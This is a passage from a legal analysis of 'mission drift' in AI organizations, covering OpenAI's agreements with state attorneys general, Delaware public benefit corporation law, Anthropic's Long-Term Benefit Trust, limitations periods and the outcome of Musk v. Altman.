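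| Commitment | An easy breach to prove | Drift that may not be a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of major changes | The nonprofit approves a sale of control without telling the state | An investor gains influence through a series of commercial contracts |
| Only the mission counts on safety | Minutes show that directors rejected a safeguard to protect revenue | Directors resolve every close question in favor of release |
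| The committee can stop a release | The company releases a model the committee has blocked | The committee never blocks anything |
| Annual public report | The company publishes no report | The report measures progress by the number of users |

The last example is plausible because OpenAI, in its 2025 letter to Bonta, cited ChatGPT's more than 500 million users as evidence that it was delivering on its mission. A company that measures its mission this way can satisfy the reporting condition every year without distinguishing its charitable success from its commercial success.

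Some of the wording also leaves room for later change. The nonprofit's mission is to stay the same "as of the Recapitalization", which may describe a single day in 2025. The 21-day notice covers changes to the company's mission but does not mention changes to the nonprofit's. The nonprofit's board may also give up the Class N shares, and with them the nonprofit's control of the company. California would presumably get notice of that as a change of control, but the agreement gives the attorney general no veto. He would have 21 days to study the transaction and, if he objected, ask a court to stop it, whereas Delaware spent about five months reviewing the 2025 plan.

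The agreement sets no penalty for a breach and sends disputes to the Superior Court in San Francisco. An attorney general who sued on the agreement might have only four years, the limit for written contracts, because section 12596 covers suits to enforce charitable trusts and certain statutes and does not mention contracts. It would be safer to claim that the same conduct also breached the charitable trust.

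### The people who do this work

The best count of state charity regulators dates from 2013 and 2014, when Lott, Boris and colleagues surveyed state offices for the Urban Institute and Columbia Law School. *State Regulation and Enforcement in the Charitable Sector* (2016) reports that about 355 lawyers and other staff oversaw charities in 48 jurisdictions, an average of between seven and eight per jurisdiction. But of 41 attorney general's offices, 16 had less than one full-time position for charities and only seven had ten or more.

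No newer headcount seems to exist, but staffing has probably not improved much. *Charitable Oversight* (Atkins, Goldman and colleagues, 2025) reports that state resources "largely remain static" while the number of charities keeps growing, with more than 300,000 new ones between 2020 and 2023. In some states, it adds, a single lawyer handles charities for only part of the week. Atkins, Goldman and colleagues are charity regulators, so they have a reason to want larger budgets.

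Small offices tend to deal with problems brought to them through complaints or filings. In the 2016 survey, fundraising abuse was the most common area of enforcement, at 62 percent, compared with 36 percent for enforcing trusts. Charities were most often required to notify the attorney general of mergers, dissolutions and sales of assets, but a charity can abandon its mission over fifteen years without any of these events.

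OpenAI's regulators had more help than most. Delaware hired outside lawyers and the investment bank Moelis. California's agreement sensibly addresses small budgets by requiring the nonprofit to reimburse the attorney general for experts, but only for reviews of transactions that need the 21-day notice. If the attorney general wants an expert to study whether the company has slowly changed its priorities since 2025, the state will probably have to pay.

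### Whether public enforcement is enough

Attorneys general can help when a donor has missed the deadline to sue, because they have standing without having given any money and, in California, have ten years to file. They can also get results without a trial. When Detroit went bankrupt in 2013, its creditors wanted the city's art collection, which was worth about $4.6 billion. Michigan's attorney general issued an opinion that the art was held in a charitable trust, and the bankruptcy court approved a plan that kept the collection intact. Atkins and colleagues credit the opinion with saving it. According to the petition against OpenAI, California regulators in the 1990s required nonprofit health organizations that were becoming businesses to put billions of dollars into independent foundations.

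Musk spent years suing OpenAI and lost without a ruling on its mission. Two attorneys general, however, got OpenAI to make a binding commitment to prioritize safety and helped keep the nonprofit in control. They did not have to prove a breach, because OpenAI wanted their agreement before it restructured.

All these successes involved a pending transaction. California received OpenAI's report of its capped-profit structure in 2020, but the known investigations by both states followed the more drastic plan of 2024. Regulators often send inquiry letters and settle matters in private, so they may have done more in those four years than the public record shows. Still, they would have had much less leverage over an organization that never needed the state's consent.

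Critics also say that attorneys general rarely confront powerful institutions, but the evidence is thin because Lott and colleagues did not measure the amount of enforcement. Attorneys general do sometimes sue large charities. Atkins and colleagues describe a recent Minnesota suit against a foundation whose president had allegedly received at least $21.8 million of its assets. However, taking money is a much simpler wrong than changing a mission and is easier to explain to a judge.

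One reason to doubt that attorneys general will enforce OpenAI's mission is that they represent states, while the mission is supposed to benefit humanity. California's agreement opens with several paragraphs about jobs, tax revenue and the company's commitment to its home state, and its first condition keeps OpenAI's headquarters there. That condition helps keep the charity within reach of California's courts, but it also gives the state a financial interest in OpenAI's growth. An attorney general who is pleased with a successful local employer could easily repeat the mistake in *Holt*, where the attorney general asked whether the changes harmed the public instead of whether they fitted the college's purpose. A donor whose claim has expired would then have to persuade the attorney general to reconsider.

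## What shareholders of a public benefit corporation can enforce

Attorneys general supervise charities, but Anthropic is not a charity and has no nonprofit parent. Its public purpose therefore depends mostly on Delaware's law of public benefit corporations (PBCs), which leaves enforcement to shareholders. OpenAI Group, which OpenAI's nonprofit controls, is also a PBC. Delaware has allowed PBCs since 2013, and nearly two dozen are publicly traded or plan to be, according to Weil's *Delaware Public Benefit Corporations*.

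### A duty that directors can easily satisfy

Section 365 of the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* requires PBC directors to balance profit, the interests of the people the company affects and the public benefit. It also gives directors a good deal of protection. They owe no duty to members of the public who have an interest in the benefit. Someone harmed by an unsafe AI model may have other claims but cannot sue the directors for neglecting the mission.

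A director meets her duty to shareholders if her decision is informed, disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Greco and Guarnera (2026), in *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties*, compare this safe harbor to the business judgment rule, under which judges normally defer to a company's directors. Owning company stock does not by itself create a conflict of interest when a director weighs profit against the public benefit. A director with $1 billion in shares can therefore vote to release a model early and still count as disinterested.

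Even a shareholder who wins may get no money. Delaware companies can excuse their directors from paying damages for careless decisions, but not for disloyal ones or ones made in bad faith. Under section 365, a director without a conflict who fails to balance the interests does not count as disloyal or acting in bad faith for this purpose, unless the charter says otherwise. The shareholder's main remedy would then be a court order about what the company does next.

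The safe harbor applies to each decision separately, so it protects slow drift well. If a board cuts its safety team by 5 percent a year for ten years, the team ends up about 40 percent smaller, but the directors only voted on the annual cuts. Each cut had a budget and a plausible business reason, and a sensible person could have approved it.

Under section 367, the plaintiffs must also together own at least 2 percent of the company's shares when they sue. If the company is listed on a national exchange, $2 million worth of shares is enough when that is less than 2 percent. Delaware Code's *Derivative suits* (2019) mentioned only derivative suits, which shareholders bring on the company's behalf, but the threshold now covers every kind of suit to enforce the balancing requirement.

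Going public can greatly lower this barrier. Anthropic expected a valuation of $1.5 trillion when it listed its shares, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report. At that valuation, 2 percent of the company would be worth $30 billion, while a $2 million stake would be little more than a millionth of the company.

### The first ruling on a change of control

No court appears to have enforced the balancing duty against a board. The most important case so far, *Drakes Landing Associates v. Tilden Park Capital Management*, ended in dismissal on July 29, 2026.

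The case concerned MPower Financing, a PBC that lends to international students and was short of cash in early 2025. Two lenders that held $108.9 million of its debt and about a quarter of its stock offered a deal that could raise their stake to 85 percent. A committee of three independent directors approved it without a stockholder vote. Other shareholders sued, alleging that the committee's financial adviser had made no serious effort to find a better offer (Morrison Foerster, *Delaware Court of Chancery Examines Fiduciary Duties of PBC Directors*, 2026).

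When directors of an ordinary Delaware company sell control of it, they must seek the best price reasonably available. Vice Chancellor Cook held that PBC directors have no such duty, because seeking the best price conflicts with their duty to balance. He left open whether courts should still examine these sales more closely than everyday decisions. He dismissed the case under the safe harbor, since the shareholders had conceded that the committee was disinterested and their complaint alleged nothing about MPower's public benefit or the people the company affected.

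The balancing duty thus helped directors defeat shareholders who wanted more money. One part of the ruling could hurt shareholders with the opposite complaint, that a board has pursued profit too hard. According to Morrison Foerster, a plaintiff who calls a decision uninformed must allege facts showing that the directors failed to inform themselves about all three interests. Read literally, this requirement would protect a board that studied its profits and ignored its mission, because the board was informed about one of the three. A later court would probably avoid that result, since such a board has not balanced the interests, but defendants will surely try the argument.

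On the day of the ruling, the law firm Wachtell Lipton wrote that choosing the PBC form is "not a free pass" and advised directors to keep a clear record that they considered the relevant interests (memo reprinted in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Wachtell Lipton Discusses Delaware Chancery Decision on Public Benefit Corporations*, 2026). Greco and Guarnera recommend recording each interest in the minutes. This is sound advice, but a board can follow it for years without the mission changing any of its decisions.

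The ruling is more useful to directors who want to protect a mission. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), the law professor Stavros Gadinis gives the example of Musk's offer for Twitter. Musk offered so much that Twitter's directors would have breached their duties to shareholders by refusing, even if they had thought he was the wrong owner. A PBC's directors could have weighed the public interest against the price.

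### How share sales divide a slow drift

A claim that directors mismanaged a company usually belongs to the company, so a shareholder has to bring it as a derivative suit. Section 327 of the Delaware Code (*Stockholder's derivative action; allegation of stock ownership*) requires her to have owned stock when the transaction she challenges took place, or to have received it later by operation of law, such as by inheritance. She also normally has to keep her shares until the case ends.

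The contemporaneous ownership rule discourages people from buying shares in order to sue, and courts apply it strictly. In *SDF Funding LLC v. Fry* (2022), an investor had held shares through one company since 1999 and moved them to another in March 2015. Shearman's *Delaware Court Of Chancery Applies Contemporaneous Ownership Requirement* explains that the second company could not sue over anything that happened before the move, even though both companies had the same owner. Delaware judges can make an exception to prevent a "complete failure of justice", but Morris James (2022) notes that they have done so when other remedies were unavailable.

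Suppose a fictional AI company, Birch PBC, departs from its mission four times, in June of 2027, 2029, 2031 and 2033. Shareholders bring a derivative suit in December 2033. The table is based on the assumptions that each departure was a separate breach, as in *Collis*, that the court borrows a three-year limitations period, and that Birch hid nothing.

| Shareholder | Owned shares | Steps she can challenge under section 327 | Steps also within three years |
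|---|---|---|---|
| Early investor | 2026 to 2030 | None, because she sold | None |
| Employee | Since 2026 | All four | 2031 and 2033 |
| Daughter of another employee | Inherited in 2032 from a mother who had owned them since 2026 | All four | 2031 and 2033 |
| Investment fund | Since 2030 | 2031 and 2033 | 2031 and 2033 |
| Buyer on the stock exchange | Since 2032 | 2033 | 2033 |

No one can sue over the first two steps because the deadline has passed. Section 327 also bars the newest shareholder from suing over the 2031 step, so she has to persuade a judge that the last small change was a breach by itself. She might describe the earlier steps as background, but she can't ask the court to undo them.

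This weakens the advantage of a stock market listing. The $2 million threshold lets many more people sue, but those who buy after the listing can't bring derivative claims over anything the company did before they bought. The best-placed challenger is probably an employee or early investor with a few million dollars in shares acquired before the listing. That person is also the most likely to have known about each step and accepted it while the shares rose in value.

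Section 327 covers only derivative suits, so a shareholder could try to sue directly instead, but she would have to show that the directors harmed her personally and not just the company. That is difficult if her objection is that the company profited by neglecting the public.

### Reports and company records

A PBC must send its stockholders a statement at least every two years on how it has promoted its public benefit. Section 366 requires the statement to include the board's objectives, its standards for measuring progress, facts based on those standards, and an assessment of the company's success. The board chooses the objectives and standards. The company does not have to publish the statement or hire an outside certifier unless its charter or bylaws require it.

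A shareholder can learn most by comparing consecutive reports. If the board counts outside safety tests in its 2028 report and customers in its 2030 report, she can see that the measure has changed and ask why.

Delaware also lets shareholders inspect certain company records for a proper purpose, such as investigating possible wrongdoing. Judges expect shareholders to inspect records before they sue. In *Drakes Landing*, minutes showing that the committee never discussed MPower's public benefit would have given the shareholders an allegation that their complaint lacked.

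Reports and records also help a defendant prove what shareholders knew. A report that mentions the end of outside testing probably puts everyone who received it on inquiry notice, including people who never opened it. A shareholder's request for records can also hurt her, because a request to investigate wrongdoing must give credible grounds for suspicion, and the company can later quote it to show that she was already suspicious. She should therefore sue soon after getting the records, because waiting four years would make a laches defense much stronger.

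The two-year reporting cycle can also use up much of the time to sue. Suppose a board openly ends outside testing in February 2028, a month after its latest report, and the next report comes out in January 2030. If a three-year period to sue began in February 2028, a shareholder who relied on the reports would have about 13 months left to inspect the records, find allies with enough shares and file.

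### Changing or dropping the purpose

Delaware used to have special voting rules for some changes involving PBCs. In the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* (2017), section 363 was headed "Certain amendments and mergers; votes required; appraisal rights". The current section sets no special vote for dropping or rewriting a public benefit, so the ordinary rule for amending a charter applies: the board proposes the change, and the holders of a majority of the voting stock must approve it, unless the charter requires more.

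A vote gives opponents a dated document, but the case of xAI, Musk's AI company, suggests that this may not be enough. CNBC reported in August 2025 that xAI, which was incorporated in Nevada in 2023 as a benefit corporation, had given up that status by May 2024, more than a year before the change became widely known. Nevada law governs xAI's status, so the Delaware rules do not apply directly, but a shareholder in either state would face a similar problem. If the company followed the right procedure, giving up the status was probably not a breach. The shareholder could then complain only about neglect that occurred while the duty existed.

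### Who could sue over OpenAI Group

OpenAI Group became a public benefit corporation in October 2025, so its shareholders cannot use the balancing duty to challenge the 2019 transfer of staff and intellectual property or the 2023 Microsoft deal. While the company is private, they also need 2 percent of its shares to sue under that duty.

In the reorganization, the nonprofit and Microsoft each received far more than the 2 percent stake needed to sue. But the nonprofit has little reason to sue directors it can replace, and Microsoft seems unlikely to sue to put the mission ahead of profit. Employees and smaller investors could combine their shares to reach 2 percent, but winning might make their own stock less valuable.

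Shareholders may have a better claim over safety. If the charter contains the attorneys general's condition that directors consider only the mission when deciding safety and security issues, a shareholder could argue that she is enforcing the charter rather than the balancing duty, and that neither the 2 percent threshold nor the safe harbor therefore applies. No court seems to have considered this argument. It would be strongest if board minutes showed that directors discussed revenue when deciding whether a model was safe to release.

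The condition may not last. A critic of the arrangement told Fortune (2026) that if the structure made it hard to sell shares to the public at a reasonable price, he would not be surprised to see OpenAI ask the attorneys general to modify the agreement.

### Who can enforce or change Anthropic's Trust

The public benefit corporation form allows directors to balance public interests against profit but does not make them directly accountable to anyone besides stockholders, according to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*. Anthropic decided early on that the form was not enough and set up the Trust to fill this gap.

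It is less clear who can hold the trustees to their own purpose. The trust agreement was not public as of early October 2026, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). An older critique, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, quotes a description that says the agreement may be enforced by the company and by groups of stockholders who have held a sufficient percentage of the equity for a sufficient time. The description doesn't specify the percentage or the time, and Anthropic may have changed the terms before it listed its shares.

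If the terms still apply, people who bought shares in November 2026 may have to wait years before they can enforce the Trust, and members of the public can never enforce it. An attorney general may not be able to either, because Anthropic set the Trust up as a purpose trust and did not describe it as charitable. A purpose trust serves a stated aim instead of named people. The company is unlikely to sue trustees who choose most of its directors.

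*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes three ways to amend the arrangement. The trustees and stockholders could agree to a change. The trustees and directors could also agree to one, but only until the trustees gained the power to elect a majority of the board. A supermajority of stockholders could act without the trustees' consent, although the required supermajority would grow over time.

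The charter in force just before the share sale contained no such override, loops found. Converting the Trust's special shares into ordinary ones required the Trust's consent and a supermajority of several classes of stock. A power to dismantle the Trust without its consent would therefore have to be in the trust agreement. Mowshowitz relies on a later document, Anthropic's registration statement, to conclude that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. That document creates a class of employee shares that carry no economic rights and vote only on certain matters.

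If Mowshowitz is right, the people who run Anthropic day to day can overrule the Trust that is supposed to supervise them. They might never need to, because trustees who know they could lose a confrontation may choose directors whom the founders already like. A claimant would then have no vote or amendment to challenge. If the founders and employees did overrule the Trust by the correct procedure, she could point to a specific event, but it probably would not be a breach.

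According to KSL, the filing requires directors to keep following the public benefit provisions even if the Trust's shares pass to someone who is not bound by Anthropic's mission. Shareholders would then have only the balancing duty to enforce, and the safe harbor would still protect directors.

### The case for investor control and flexible purposes

Anthropic's founders and lawyers chose many of these features deliberately. The 2023 account calls the Trust a "modest experiment" and the stockholders' power to amend it a "failsafe" against the trustees' actions. Five trustees who were wrong about a dangerous technology, or who had fallen under someone's influence, could do great damage if nobody could remove their powers. Investors may also be more willing to fund expensive research if they can end the trustees' control. A paper that Fortune describes similarly argues that Anthropic's structure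 is a better model than OpenAI's, in which investors have no such power over the nonprofit.

There is also a good argument for a broad purpose. If Anthropic's founders had written specific safety tests into the charter in 2021, the tests might be useless by now, and directors would then have to choose between obeying the charter and making the models safe. Judges know less than directors about which tests matter. Without the safe harbor, any investor with $2 million in shares could take an ordinary disagreement about safety to court.

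The drawback is that the company largely evaluates itself. Experts told ABC News that Anthropic has wide leeway in deciding how to measure whether it benefits society. Sarah Kreps, director of Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, said the real test will come when the public benefit becomes costly, and wondered whether competition from Chinese models would lead American companies to rethink their safeguards.

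These arguments support letting shareholders change a mission by an open vote more than they support weak court review of everything directors do between votes. Shareholders who want to end the Trust have to organize, persuade other holders and win a supermajority vote. A board can give the mission slightly less weight each year without doing any of this, and its shareholders may never see a decision bad enough to fall outside the safe harbor.

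## Testing the claim that slow drift escapes the courts

The claim that slow drift escapes the courts more often than sudden change depends on five premises:

1. The early steps in a drift are too small or unclear to sue over.
2. Those steps still give people notice, which starts the time to sue.
3. Courts treat the later steps as consequences of the early ones, so the later steps start no new period.
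4. The people who can sue leave the organization or come to accept the change.
5. Public enforcers seldom act.

If all five are true, nobody can challenge slow drift at the start because there is no case yet, and nobody can challenge it later because the case is too old or the possible claimants have gone. Opponents of a sudden change, by contrast, can point to a clear breach and have the full limitations period to sue.

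### Steps too small to sue over

Courts sometimes act on early steps. The trustees in *Holt* sued over board resolutions and a new name, without waiting for the college to stop teaching osteopathy, and the California Supreme Court let the suit proceed. A precise duty also makes small steps easier to challenge. If a trust must spend its income on scholarships, a trustee who spends $5,000 of it to redecorate his office breaches that duty.

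Still, a suit over the office would cost far more than $5,000, so probably nobody would bring one. A step can be "too small to sue over" because it is lawful so far, or because it is unlawful but not worth a lawyer's fee. Only an unlawful step can start the deadline running.

Musk claimed that OpenAI had promised to keep its for-profit arm a "small adjunct", as OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy recalled in The American Lawyer's *Litigators of the Week* (2026). Small steps could easily erode such a promise, because an adjunct can grow into the main business without anyone being able to name the day it happened. Musk testified that he had no reason to sue in 2019 because a cap on investors' returns was compatible with OpenAI's staying a nonprofit, according to Finet in *Jury Finds Elon Musk Waited Too Long to Sue OpenAI*.

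The premise is therefore most convincing for charities with broad purposes and for public benefit corporations, whose directors can defend each decision under Delaware's safe harbor. It is much weaker for a trust with exact terms.

### Notice before there is a claim

If the early steps were lawful, knowing about them should not start the limitations period, even if they looked suspicious. Early notice threatens a later suit only if the early steps were breaches that nobody thought worth a lawsuit, or if a court defines the wrong so broadly that it treats suspicion about an early step as knowledge of a later one.

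Microsoft's defense could easily have led jurors to see its three deals with OpenAI as one long event that Musk had watched without objecting, even though the deals gave Microsoft different rights. Its lawyers went through the three deals with Satya Nadella, its chief executive, and asked whether Musk had called to object to each. Nadella said no each time, although Musk had Nadella's personal number. Russell Cohen then ended his closing argument by telling the jurors to remember Musk's 2020 post about Microsoft. Musk's claims failed despite his explanation, reported by Finet, that he did not sue in 2020 because Altman had reassured him that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit.

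The verdict does not prove that courts start the limitations period before a breach occurs. The jurors may have thought that any breach was complete by 2020 and that Musk knew enough about it to sue.

Beneficiaries of private trusts are better protected than shareholders against notice that starts the limitations period early. Courts let beneficiaries rely on their trustee, and in some cases the period starts only when the trustee repudiates the trust. For shareholders, one company report can put all of them on notice.

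### Later steps as consequences of early ones

This premise has the least support in the case law. Under *Aryeh*, each new breach of a recurring duty starts its own limitations period. *Tibble* lets members of a retirement plan sue over a recent failure to monitor an old investment, and *Collis* applies separate accrual to Delaware directors. A trustee who keeps misspending money, or a charity that keeps breaking a donor's condition, can therefore still be sued. Directors who neglect a public benefit may also still be sued, but that is less certain.

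The premise holds when an early step was so large that the later ones followed from it, as when a charity hands over all its patents in the first year. But such a charity has made a sudden change that nobody challenged in time, rather than drifting in small steps. OpenAI's transfer of nearly all its staff and intellectual property after March 2019 fits that description quite well, so *Musk v. Altman* is weaker evidence about slow drift than it first appears.

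A late claimant can recover more after a gradual drift than after a sudden change. In the example of ten yearly payments of $10 million, a donor who sued at the end of the tenth year could still recover $30 million under separate accrual. If the board had given away the whole $100 million in one vote in the first year, she would recover nothing. The advantage of a sudden change for claimants is that people are more likely to notice it and sue promptly.

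### People who leave or go along

Most organizations keep gaining new people who have a right to sue. A charity appoints new directors, and *Turner* protects a director whose colleagues remove her after she has sued. The Robertson family sued Princeton 41 years after the gift. A private trust usually has named beneficiaries with a direct interest in where the money goes, and their rights do not depend on serving on a board.

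Charities have fewer people with the power or incentive to challenge drift than the objection suggests. Atkins and colleagues write that, with almost no exceptions, only a state attorney general can enforce a gift after the donor has died. They add that a nonprofit's board members have no ownership stake in it, so they have no financial incentive to supervise it rigorously.

The nonprofit law expert Rose Chan Loui suggested before the trial, in the interview *Judge plants a legal time bomb under OpenAI*, that Judge Gonzalez Rogers could appoint a "special interest party" if she thought the attorney general was failing to act for political reasons. But a judge cannot appoint anyone unless somebody has brought the dispute to court. Musk had already sued, and had his donations to rely on, when she later recognized that he had a special interest.

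In a company, the ownership rule for derivative suits lets new shareholders challenge only the steps taken since they bought their shares. Older shareholders could challenge more, but they may have profited from the drift and so have little reason to sue. The claim that slow drift escapes the courts is therefore fairly strong for charities and companies, but weak for private trusts.

### How often the state acts

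The agreements that California and Delaware reached with OpenAI in 2025 show that attorneys general can win concessions without a trial. It is also hard to know how often they act, because much of their work isn't public. In the survey by Lott and colleagues, 98 percent of respondents reported using correspondence with organizations as an enforcement tool, 88 percent settlements, and 79 percent injunctions or other formal litigation. These figures seem to show which tools the offices use, but not how often.

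Most state charity offices employ few people, which is the best evidence for the premise. They can probably look closely at only a small share of charities, and one that still files its forms on time is unlikely to stand out. The Internal Revenue Service provides little backup. It examines less than 1 percent of tax-exempt organizations a year, according to a report that Atkins and colleagues cite.

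The premise is strongest for a company with no charitable parent, because usually no public official enforces its mission. Alnoor Ebrahim, who studies mission-driven organizations at Tufts University, says in Tufts Now's *Elon Musk Lost, but Did the Public Interest Lose Too?* (2026) that attorneys general have a role in protecting the public's interest in nonprofits. But most AI companies are for-profits, he says, and the public has less leverage over them.

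### The case for deadlines

Even someone who accepts all five premises has reason to want courts to keep the deadlines, because they protect people who may have done nothing wrong. Some of the reasons for deadlines also apply especially strongly to a dispute over a founding mission.

Evidence often gets weaker with age. Musk's trial depended partly on what a few people had promised one another in 2017 and 2018. William Savitt, who led OpenAI's defense, told The American Lawyer that only Musk testified that Altman and Brockman had made false promises about the organization's future structure. Savitt was describing his own victory, but the problem is real, because even when emails survive, the conversations that explain them depend on memory. By 2026 those memories were at least eight years old.

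Like laches, deadlines also protect the employees and investors who have come to rely on a change.

A third reason is that a claimant with unlimited time can wait to see whether the organization succeeds, without losing anything if it fails, and sue only once there is a fortune at stake. Musk gave about $38 million, and his damages expert traced $134 billion of OpenAI's value to those gifts, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). That is roughly 3,500 times what he gave. Finet gives OpenAI's valuation as $20 billion in 2022, when Musk says he realized what had happened, and OPB reports that it was $852 billion by the verdict.

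This argument is weaker in charity cases than in ordinary business disputes. Musk asked for the money to go to OpenAI's nonprofit (The Next Web, *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit*, 2026), so he would not have profited directly from the damages. The alleged harm also grew with the company, since the charity had much less to take in 2019. But a claimant can have other reasons to wait. Musk founded xAI, a competitor, in 2023, and a suit that threatened OpenAI's structure was far more useful to a competitor than to a retired donor.

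### What *Gabelli* adds

Chief Justice Roberts forcefully defended legal deadlines in the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Gabelli v. Securities & Exchange Commission* (2013). The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of financial markets, had accused two men of letting one investor profit from out-of-date prices in a mutual fund in return for an investment in a hedge fund that one of the men ran. The alleged scheme lasted from 1999 until August 2002, and the two men did not disclose it to the mutual fund's other investors. The SEC had five years to seek civil penalties, and it sued in April 2008.

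An appeals court allowed the claim, reasoning that the five years began only when the SEC discovered the fraud or reasonably could have. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed, holding that the five years began when the fraud occurred, so the claim for penalties was too late.

Roberts relied on repose, the idea that people should eventually be free of the threat of a lawsuit. He quoted an earlier decision that "even wrongdoers are entitled to assume that their sins may be forgotten". He accepted that victims of fraud need extra time, because "[m]ost of us do not live in a state of constant investigation". But the SEC's job is to investigate, and it can demand records and question witnesses before it sues. Roberts also thought courts would struggle to decide when a large agency "knew" something, since it may have hundreds of employees in dozens of offices.

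This reasoning supports a discovery rule for donors, who, as Atkins and colleagues point out, often cannot check how a charity spent their money. Its implications for attorneys general are less clear. *Gabelli* interpreted a federal statute on penalties, so it does not govern a state's suit to restore charitable assets. Roberts also distinguished a 1918 case in which the government was itself a victim, having lost land to a company's fraud, and got the benefit of the discovery rule.

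An attorney general who sues to recover a charity's assets is somewhere in between, because she is a public enforcer but seeks to restore property rather than punish. If California's attorney general asked for more than ten years to sue because a drift had been hard to discover, the defendant would cite *Gabelli*. The state could answer that a charity office with less than one full-time employee has little in common with the SEC. That answer might fail, because Roberts treated the difficulty of judging an agency's resources as one more reason to refuse it extra time.

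According to *Gabelli*, the main benefit of a deadline is a fixed date, which is hard to set when a mission drifts. OpenAI won because Musk sued too late, but establishing that took 21 months of litigation and a three-week trial. Roberts noted that Congress has sometimes combined a discovery rule with an absolute limit. One statute gives the government six years from when it should have known the facts, but never more than ten from the act. Such a limit protects defendants better than a discovery rule alone, though in a case of drift a court would still have to choose which act to count from.

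### Three ways to lose a drift suit

Suppose a charity that runs a library slowly turns it into a wedding venue, and a donor sues and loses. The court may have found that she sued too late, or that she gave for the charity's general purposes and so had no condition to enforce. Or the charity's members may have properly voted to add events to its purposes, and the charity may have paid for the weddings with money it was free to use. Only the first explanation would be evidence that deadlines protect drift. A useful test is whether the donor would have won if she had sued on the first possible day.

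OpenAI's side made all three arguments. It said that Musk sued too late. Michigan Public (2026) reported that Eddy told the jury Musk's money came without conditions, so he "does not have a charitable trust to enforce". The defense also argued that OpenAI had stayed true to its mission. Eddy said afterward that the mission would not have been feasible without for-profit partnerships, and Law360 reports that defense lawyers repeatedly pointed to the nonprofit's value of roughly $200 billion.

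The jury decided only that Musk sued too late, so the verdict doesn't show whether the deadline changed the outcome. If no trust ever existed, he would have lost even if he had sued in 2019, and the deadline only shortened the dispute. But if a trust existed and OpenAI breached it, OpenAI escaped liability because of the deadline.

Courts have dismissed few of the best-known suits over a charity's purpose for being filed too late. The Hardts in Missouri and the heir in *Russell v. Yale* lost because they had no standing. The limitations period barred only a small part of the Robertsons' claim, and they then settled. Hahnemann's board won part of its case because the statute allowed it to amend the hospital's purposes. These cases are not a representative sample, but they suggest that the rules on who may sue could protect drift at least as much as the deadlines do.

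### How lawyers and scholars read the verdict

The lead lawyers disagreed about whether the jury had decided anything important. Savitt called the verdict "substantive" and said Musk had held back his claims to use them as a weapon against a competitor. Steven Molo, for Musk, called the limitations defense "technical" and stressed that there was no finding on the charitable trust.

Molo has the better reading of what the jury found, although the jurors did decide a factual question about what Musk knew or should have known. They did not have to decide why he had waited. Savitt also told the Daily Journal that the facts showed OpenAI to be a "not-for-profit, mission-driven organization", but the jury made no such finding.

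Musk's side also overstated what was at stake for other charities. In his opening statement, Molo warned jurors that if they did not find OpenAI liable, anyone could take over a nonprofit and use its assets to make money, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI verdict leaves bigger AI questions unresolved* (2026). The verdict was about one donor's knowledge, so it does not make such takeovers legal. A donor who sues before the deadline can still make all of Musk's arguments, and the defendants cannot use Musk's delay against that donor.

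Murray and Andhov take the case as evidence that it is difficult to rely on private individuals to enforce the rules for nonprofits. This seems right, since Musk had more money than almost any other donor, excellent lawyers and early access to OpenAI's plans, and he still got no ruling on its mission. But his case was also an unusually poor test of private enforcement, because he was a competitor and had complained in public four years before he sued. A donor without that history might do better in court, but probably couldn't afford a three-week trial.

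Philanthropy Roundtable, which campaigns for donors' rights, regrets that the verdict left the question of donor intent open. It points out that a gift agreement is not always a binding contract and can be hard to enforce. By May 22, 2026, Musk had asked Gonzalez Rogers for permission to appeal while other claims were still pending, and OpenAI had opposed the request, according to The American Lawyer. An appeal might not settle the question of donor intent either. Murray and Andhov expect any appeal to deal with a narrow legal question, perhaps when a reasonable plaintiff should have understood that OpenAI had changed.

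Ebrahim thinks the trial overlooked the drift itself. OpenAI's mission statement once committed it to AI that "safely benefits humanity" and to work "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". The current version omits "safely" and the phrase about financial return. Ebrahim overstates the effect when he says these changes make the mission effectively meaningless, because the agreements with the two attorneys general still require the company's directors to consider only the mission on safety and security issues. But he is right that this "steady erosion" received little attention. One likely reason is that Musk's claims depended on the terms of his own gifts, and he had stopped giving in 2020. A court hearing a donor's case may have little reason to examine changes an organization makes to its mission statement after the donor's last gift.

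A more hopeful view is that company law already helps regulate AI. Gadinis (2026), in *The Law of the Corporation as AI Law*, describes the case as a fight over AI's future that two founders took to court instead of to Congress or the public. Although Musk did not get the order he wanted, the lawsuit was useful because it brought out evidence that no regulator had published, including Brockman's private notes.

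### What reported cases cannot show

The claim that slow drift escapes the courts is about how often this happens, and reported cases are a poor guide to that. A donor whose lawyer tells her in the fifth year that she has missed a three-year deadline normally doesn't sue, so no court records her complaint. If many donors do the same, reported cases understate the importance of deadlines. But a charity may also quietly return to its purpose after a regulator writes to it with concerns. If that happens often, reported cases make enforcement look weaker than it is.

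Regulators themselves know little about the second possibility. Lott and colleagues write that most enforcement actions get little attention and are unknown even to other agencies in the same state. They add that people in the field believe officials underreport their work on sensitive matters, especially governance, the category mission drift is most likely to fall into.

Their survey doesn't count suits that courts dismissed for lateness or lack of standing. It can show that many offices are small, but not how many drifting charities those offices missed.

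The cases that reach a published decision are unusual in other ways. Musk and the Robertsons, unlike most donors, were fighting over enormous sums. *Holt* and *Queen of Angels* both involved changes closer to sudden than gradual. There are few decisions about truly gradual drift, which may be because courts turn such cases away, because nobody brings them, or because most gradual change is lawful and few people mind it.

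A proper test would start with a sample of organizations rather than lawsuits. Researchers could take several hundred charities that had left their original purpose, some in a single transaction and some over a decade, and record whether anyone with standing objected, whether a regulator intervened, and why any suit failed. They would also have to judge which changes were breaches, since lawful changes don't count as escaping the courts.

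## Contracts and statutes that would make drift easier to challenge

Founders and donors can remove some of these obstacles before any money changes hands by making promises easy to check and naming someone to check them. Sherlock Hibbs, an investment banker, tried this in his 2002 will, with mixed results.

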